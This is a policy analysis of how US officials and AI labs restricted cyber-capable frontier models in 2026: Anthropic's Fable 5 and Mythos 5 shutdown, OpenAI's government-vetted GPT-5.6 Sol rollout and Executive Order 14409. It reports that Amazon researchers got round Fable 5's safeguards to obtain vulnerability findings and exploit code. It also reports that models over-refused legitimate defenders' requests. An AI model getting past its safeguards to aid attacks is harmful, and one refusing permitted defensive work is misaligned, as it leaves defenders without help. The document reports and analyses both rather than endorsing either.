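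Good evidence shows that safeguards also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Verification did not always prevent refusals. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for them, kept refusing their requests, which was one reason OpenAI retrained its successor.

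OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. They could interrupt long-running tasks and even work that had no obvious connection to security. A refusal may delay a researcher by only an hour, but a defender who has to apply for a higher tier during an attack may lose time when it matters most. Organisations probably do better to apply before they need access.

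### Similar programmes at Anthropic and Google

Google and Anthropic have moved in the same direction. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, it gave vetted defenders access first, an approach closer to Glasswing than to most of Daybreak. A week later, Anthropic folded Glasswing into its three-tier Cyber Verification Program. By November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems looked much more alike than they had in April. Anthropic had started by inviting participants and later added applications, whereas OpenAI had taken applications from the start and later added a small group for its strongest models.

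### What OpenAI asks of governments

OpenAI's programme is voluntary and covers only OpenAI's models. In October the company published a blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, in which it also asks governments for binding rules. The rules would require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, services that host and run models, organisations that offer AI products to the public, and users.

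The second group matters because many customers run open-weight models through hosting companies, and a rule could require those companies to watch for abuse. It would not cover attackers who use their own hardware.

The blueprint also calls for investment in fixing older problems, such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive tools become widely available. OpenAI also wants public institutions strong enough to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

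## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the US government stops a release

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that evening, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the licence requirement as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

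Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

### From launch to shutdown

The launch should not have surprised officials. Anthropic had told the government about it several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

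But the Glasswing expansion had already damaged trust. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials first threatened export controls over a similar foreign user of Mythos, and the NSA was pushing for the controls before Fable 5 came out.

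The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan write that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

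The two sides describe Friday differently. Officials say they spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. The NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration thought the evidence sufficient, Digital Today reports, and Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making the wrong decision. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. But Amazon had already told the company about its finding, and in that day's calls Anthropic argued that other models could do the same. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

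### How the limits ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. The first restrictions ended on 26 June. In a letter described in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Many of the approved companies belonged to Glasswing, according to Hiru News. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

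For the next few days, the model with fewer safeguards was cleared for use while the one with more remained unavailable. That makes sense only if officials trusted vetted users more than safeguards.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments. When a model significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, the company will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard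 for all developers. The published list sets no deadlines or penalties.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic continued to offer separate public and restricted versions after the dispute. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

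### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never nearly this broadly. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

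Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second citation odd, because the letter covered foreigners from every country and didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

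These rules cover foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American firm that shows controlled designs to a German engineer in San Francisco who has no green card has legally exported them to Germany.

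It is much less clear what a company "releases" when the engineer only types questions into a model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control. The weights in the first row are the numbers that make up a model.

| Possible export | Who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign staff who work with them | Few, but ordinary users never receive the weights |
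| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter names the models and no particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export rules have not traditionally covered software used over the internet |

Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he wrote that the day before the letter became public, and the letter's wording weakened the argument about dangerous answers. The Harvard essay, written with the text available, is more sceptical. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

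The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on a large number of answers from the original. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports leaves out compiled code, even though people can laboriously work out the source code from it.

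In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a need for the bill because existing law didn't clearly cover remote use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech.

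Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the directive a week later, so the judge had no order left to cancel. Judging by the published text, a control on the weights looks defensible, but the case for cutting off ordinary users looks weak.

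### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship, and the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States. Many requests also don't come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which may pass on requests from foreign staff or contractors.

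Anthropic could have applied for licences through a government website, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That is hardly practical for a mass-market product. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company had good reason not to guess who was American.

A nationality rule also fit the danger officials described poorly. Axios reported that Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries. A jailbreak also works just as well for an American criminal. But in practice the letter got both models taken down, as officials had asked at 1 p.m.

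### Whether the danger justified the order

Gizmodo reported that the letter did not mention cybersecurity, so what is known about the government's reasons comes mostly from interviews and social media. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, besides being concerned about the jailbreak, officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion might justify a tighter Glasswing list, but it doesn't explain why the public had to lose access to Fable 5.

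The jailbreak was therefore the main argument for the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

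Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. He also led an open letter against the order, which more than 100 security and technology executives signed. Many of them had a stake too, since their teams use such models.

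Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is hard to see what CAISI found in June that justified a recall.

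A better argument for caution is that officials could reasonably have feared someone would get further than Amazon did. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a small failure lets through something harmless, and it says Amazon's technique got only into this safety margin. But the company also expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks, and by its own account the model behind Fable's safeguards is better at hacking than all but the most skilled humans. The remedy didn't fit this argument, however, because the new classifier targets the behaviour in Amazon's report and the general risk remained when the controls ended.

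The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

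Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos, although GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. None of this proves bad faith, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier for officials to answer.

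### What the shutdown cost and what it gained

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days offline for Fable 5, most of the first three weeks after its launch. The approved American organisations waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

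Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Most could switch to Opus 4.8 and lost little more than quality and some time. Losing access was a bigger problem for businesses that had built products around Fable 5, such as Legion.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the halt would cut short companies' searches for vulnerabilities and further reduce the limited time defenders have to act (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). The effect may have been smaller than she feared. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, which should include Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks.

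No one knows how many repairs the shutdown delayed. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities still rose between June and July, but the rise doesn't rule out a delay, because companies often publish a flaw weeks after they find it.

The benefits are even harder to measure. Officials cited a risk but no attack that used Fable 5, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The shutdown may have prevented an attack that nobody will ever hear about. Its known results were a stricter classifier, a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and closer cooperation between Anthropic and government testers. Anthropic could probably have done all of this with the model still online.

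The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate. RUSI argues that the episode strengthened the push for home-grown models because it showed that allies could lose access to a frontier model overnight. In the US, a lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer for government testing if it thought the results were wrong and could lead to such drastic action.

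### Stopping a model after its launch

If officials had objected before 9 June, Anthropic could have trained the new classifier before anyone depended on Fable 5. A delay before launch still costs the developer money and keeps a useful tool from defenders, but it doesn't break products that customers have already built. It also gives the two sides more time to argue about evidence than the afternoon they had on 12 June.

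One advantage of acting later is that more people have tried the model. Amazon's researchers reported their technique within days of the launch, after thousands of hours of official and private testing. Other weaknesses will appear only once a model is in wide use, so a government that reviews models before release may still want some power to act afterwards.

That power has limits. Switching off a model does not stop attackers from using vulnerabilities they have already found with it. The Commerce Department also could not have recalled Fable 5 if it had been an open-weight model.

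Anthropic complained that the June order had no clear standard, no published evidence and no fair process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, similarly criticised making policy by private letter. Anthropic did not object to a government veto in principle. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

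Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. But an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would now have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. After June, a developer that skipped the process risked having the government stop its release days after launch.

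## GPT-5.6 Sol: the US government approves customers one by one

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026. Instead, at the Trump administration's request, it gave access that day to about 20 companies, all approved by the government. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. The limits applied to Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and to the cheaper Terra and Luna.

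Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the OpenAI case as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launching it. The order that took Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier came after they had launched.

### The request

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before the request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer or to start with so few.

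The national cyber director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, made the request. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told his staff about the limited release and spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* describes the conversation more bluntly, saying Lutnick warned Altman against a public release without the agencies' approval. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

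A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports the comparison. It reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploitation skills, and used about a third as many output tokens.

But it is hard to tell how officials decided which models to restrict. That Monday, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also rivalled Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted how little pushback it got, possibly because only vetted defenders could use it, while OpenAI meant GPT-5.6 for everyone. That doesn't really explain why the limits covered Terra, which OpenAI describes as about as good as the already public GPT-5.5, unless officials thought Terra was better at hacking than its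 general performance suggested.

### How a customer got approved

OpenAI sent the government a list of names and got feedback on it. Its executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House was approving customers, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Altman later said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the wider approval process (Quartz, 2026). It is not public which of them, if any, ruled on individual customers.

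It is also unclear how long each decision took. Officials had approved the first customers by 26 June, two days after Altman told his staff about the plan, but OpenAI has not said when it submitted their names. It is not known whether officials turned anyone down, or whether they saw anything about a customer beyond its name.

OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week, including some from abroad. Even if it did, the total may have stayed small, because on 8 July *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) still described a preview for about 20 partners.

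OpenAI did not name the customers, so outsiders can't tell how many were defending important software. Most of the verified defenders in Trusted Access for Cyber must have waited for Sol along with the public. OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from cyber defenders and others.

Some earlier testers may have lost access too. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot company T3 Chat, wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He didn't say why he lost it, but he posted on the day of the general release, so the government's list is a plausible reason.

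Thirteen days is a short head start for defenders. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, the average patch took more than four weeks. A well-staffed vendor might do better, but only if it was on the list.

### Why OpenAI agreed

The White House denies that it approved anything. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the executive order of 2 June, which does not authorise mandatory licensing.

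OpenAI also presented its cooperation as voluntary but reluctant. On 26 June it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", and called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

Both statements could be literally true. Officials may have commented on a list, and OpenAI may then have decided to leave out anyone they objected to. But this is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, and even harder to reconcile with the commerce secretary's reported warning to him not to launch without approval.

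The request had force because the government had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls those controls an implicit threat to every developer. Their legal basis was weak, at least for ordinary users, but they still took both models offline within hours. A company might win in court a year later, but it would have to stay in business until then.

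A rough calculation shows why agreeing made sense. Complying delayed OpenAI's release by 13 days, while Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. Counting only days, refusal would be the worse choice if it had more than a 72% chance of bringing a similar shutdown. But a day offline after launch does more harm than a day's delay before it. If it does three times as much harm, for example, the threshold falls to 24%. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI may well have put the risk higher than that.

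The government had other kinds of leverage. OpenAI had a contract to provide AI for classified military systems, and it would need officials' goodwill for every later launch. OpenAI also had reason to hope the limits would be brief, because the government had said it supported a wider release if further testing raised no concerns. When the June order came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had warned that it gave the executive branch almost unlimited leverage, since a company that said no to the president would have to live with the consequences.

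An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. Legion, the customer that sued over Fable 5, could ask a judge to cancel a letter with a date and a legal citation. A company that failed to get onto the Sol list had no such document, so it would first have had to show that the government had made a decision, which the White House denied.

### The tests before general release

The limited stage ended after CAISI did more testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced that it would release all three models that Thursday.

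Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them. He said the company had made "many changes" but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He called the government's technical capabilities impressive, and said testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The praise is fairly warm given that OpenAI had just lost two weeks of sales, but Altman would need the same officials' cooperation for his next model.

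In OpenAI's own tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equal to running one GPU for about 80 years, on automated attempts to break the safeguards.

OpenAI would have continued some of the testing even without the government. It planned two more weeks of attacks by human experts, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. It also wanted to check whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. With an open launch on 26 June, this testing would have happened while the public was using the model. The delay let OpenAI fix problems before the public release, which is a benefit, though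 nobody outside the company can say how large.

Sol's own refusals often failed in OpenAI's later test, so the clearance can't have meant that they were nearly unbreakable. Officials must have accepted some risk, but neither Axios nor Quartz reports what result would have blocked the model's release.

Lutnick may have insisted on hearing from every relevant agency because of the Anthropic dispute, in which the NSA pushed for export controls even though CAISI, by Anthropic's account, thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. If every agency has to agree beforehand, a developer is less likely to face unexpected restrictions afterwards, but approval has to wait for the slowest or most cautious agency.

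### The reports of July

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report from 17 July, eight days after Sol's general release. Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies would need the administration's agreement before they brought partners into any launch, which would have taken the choice of early users away from Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

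The government was to approve customers through Gold Eagle, a new federal programme. Quartz (2026), also summarising CNBC, describes it as a central body with authority to decide which partners got new models. The White House again replied that its dealings with developers were voluntary and that it did not approve releases.

The official announcement of Gold Eagle was mainly about collecting and ranking vulnerability reports and coordinating the search for more vulnerabilities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that the announcement left open who would take part and which developers would supply models. The claim that Gold Eagle would control access comes from anonymous sources, not from the announcement.

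Their account was plausible, though, because by then the government had chosen users for both companies. Besides the Sol customers, Lutnick had cleared more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5. DW noted that the administration had not said how it vetted these organisations or on what grounds they would get access.

Later events suggest that officials did not take full control of who gets access. OpenAI itself picked the first testers of GPT-6 Astra in September, but since October Anthropic has reviewed each application for its least restricted tier with the government. Much of the arrangement is still not public. Fortune (2026) reported that when the administration finished its framework for reviewing new models in August, it did not publish the list of "trusted partners" who would get them early.

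### What officials know about a customer

The best argument for letting officials choose customers is that they can know things OpenAI can't. An intelligence agency might have learned that a foreign government secretly controls a supplier, or that hackers are already inside a company's network. The agency may be unable to share this without exposing its source. Officials can still act on it by objecting to a customer without saying why.

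Something like this may explain why officials objected to a South Korean telecoms company in Glasswing. A developer has little chance of checking alone whether the officials' suspicion was right.

Officials also answer for national security in a way that companies don't. If someone used a new model to shut down a power grid, the public would expect the government to explain why it hadn't acted. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, written when the White House objected to the expansion of Glasswing, argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy such capabilities, but it calls that intervention an "extremely sub-optimal solution", partly because the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment.

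Acting before launch was also much less disruptive than what happened to Anthropic, because no customers depended on the public version of GPT-5.6 yet. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, even Mowshowitz, a harsh critic, thinks the first few weeks of such a process add little delay, because other preparations need that time anyway.

But this is a better argument for letting the government veto customers than for making it approve every one. Secret intelligence probably concerns only a few companies. Officials have little to add about the others, which OpenAI usually knows better.

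Suppose two American penetration-testing firms ask for Sol. Both have real clients, and neither appears in any intelligence file. One has used OpenAI's models for two years without trouble, while the other keeps asking for attacks on live websites and rewording its requests when the model refuses. OpenAI can tell them apart because it reviews patterns of behaviour across an account's conversations. A government official who has only a list of names can't, unless OpenAI shares its records, which would raise privacy problems.

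The developer may also know whether a customer will use the model internally or build it into a product for thousands of other people. The government can approve a company and still know little about who will send the requests.

### No criteria and no appeal

Most of the criticism was about how officials decided, and much of it came from people who accept that governments have some role. "No law. No process. No oversight," said Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, according to AsiaOne. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had been under an informal licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

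Investors and executives made a more practical complaint. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). A company that doesn't know why it was left off the list doesn't know what to change to qualify for the next one.

Approving customers one by one also leaves obvious room for favouritism. A software company that gets the best coding model two weeks before its rivals has a modest advantage, which becomes large if the lead is six months. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Or the president might hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested.

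These are hypothetical cases, and no evidence has emerged that favouritism shaped the Sol list. The administration's treatment of OpenAI weakened the suspicion that it only wanted to punish Anthropic. But in July Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government equity stake, while disputing some reports about it. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest whenever it decided who could use a rival's model. With the names and criteria secret, outsiders could not check whether that interest had affected a decision.

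Officials can justify keeping some checks secret, but not all of them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that developers could game the benchmarks that regulation would need. A hostile government could similarly design a front company to meet a published checklist. Officials could still say what kinds of customer qualify, set a deadline for each answer and let a rejected company ask a second official to review the decision. The US government already lets people appeal when it denies them a security clearance, even though some of the evidence may be classified.

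The harm from one 13-day delay was probably small. Mowshowitz put the American lead over Chinese models at roughly nine months, so even a two-month delay would leave about seven. He also noted that the limits slow releases but not research, because OpenAI can keep training its next model while the public waits for the current one. If the delays grew to many months, customers could turn to Chinese models that no American official had reviewed, and the gap between the models developers had and those the public could use would widen.

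## Executive Order 14409: a 30-day government review, then trusted partners

Officials vetted GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers without published rules, but the government was already working on a standing procedure. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities before release, and 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

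### From a classified test to general release

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of building a classified set of tests for cyber ability and deciding how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access, work with officials to choose trusted partners, and let those partners use the model before the public does.

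| Step | Who acts | Time limit | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA, advised by other agencies | 60 days from the order | The test and threshold themselves, which are secret |
| Decide whether a model is covered | The NSA's director | None | How a developer could contest the decision |
| Give the government access | The developer | Up to 30 days | What happens if officials find a serious problem |
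| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government | None | The criteria, and who decides if the two disagree |
| Let partners use the model | The developer | None | How long partners have it before the public |
| Release the model generally | The developer | None | Whether officials' concerns should delay it |

The NSA's director makes the decision but must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Despite its experience testing models, CAISI does not appear in the order, and its parent body, NIST, has only an advisory role.

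The test covers only cyber ability, so the scheme as written would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The review also sets no standard that a model must pass. Officials can share their assessment with the developer, but the order doesn't let them extend the 30 days or block the release. If they find something alarming on day 29, they have to persuade the developer to wait or use another law, as they did with Fable 5.

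### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the government has access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service describes this correctly, but many reports describe the 30 days as a period before public launch. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that the government and its partners would both get models 30 days before public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also counted back from the public release.

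Suppose officials receive a model on 1 March and have sole access for the full 30 days. Partners then get it on 31 March. If the developer gives them 60 days, the public gets it on 30 May. On the common reading of the order, the public would get it on 31 March, and partners would have to do all their work during the government's review.

The order separates the government review from the defenders' head start. It sets a maximum length only for the review, and it sets no minimum for the head start. A developer could give partners the model one day before everyone else and still comply with the text. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, even a four-week head start left the attacker ahead of the average patch.

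The review also gives defenders outside government less time to prepare. If open-weight models reach the same hacking ability 17 to 30 weeks after the best closed ones, a full 30-day review leaves partners at most 13 to 26 of those weeks. The government can start fixing its own systems during the review, but other defenders, such as water companies, have to wait.

### The May draft and the licensing clause

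Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The biggest change to the review was its length, which fell from up to 90 days in the draft to up to 30 in the signed order. Industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. EDUCAUSE counts both periods back from public release, which is wrong for the signed order, so its account of the draft may have the same mistake. If partners had also had to wait 90 days, defenders could have lost 13 of the 17 to 30 weeks.

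The White House defended the result as a balance between innovation and security. Spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", IAPP reported. Thirty days may be tight, though, because OpenAI had been showing Sol to officials for about a month before its limited launch, and the government then took almost two more weeks to clear it.

The order also rules out a licensing requirement for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one anyway without a supporting statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

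The clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what its own section authorises, and another provision preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Fable 5 without contradicting the order's wording, whether or not those controls have a sound legal basis. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer under pressure couldn't sue based on the clause alone.

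This is why the Center for American Progress considers the scheme voluntary "in name only". The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order directs the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse, again voluntary, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to handle the long lists of software flaws that early access produces. It is meant to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches. The result was Gold Eagle, which anonymous sources said in July would also approve customers.

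If five companies use similar models to scan the same file-compression library and find the same flaw, its maintainer may get five reports with five different publication deadlines. A clearinghouse could assign the scan to one company, check the result and send the maintainer a single report. By Garrity's count, duplicates made up more than a fifth of Anthropic's public ledger.

But coordination doesn't give the maintainer more time to write patches. The order told the White House budget office to look for federal grants that could go to people developing AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities. It didn't include a similar instruction about paying maintainers, even though repair is much slower than detection. Better ranking would still help, because a volunteer with time for only three patches could choose the most important ones.

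Another provision could help defenders who were not among the first members of Project Glasswing. It directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools can include covered frontier models. A rural hospital might not know how to use one, so it would probably need a security company to run the model for it.

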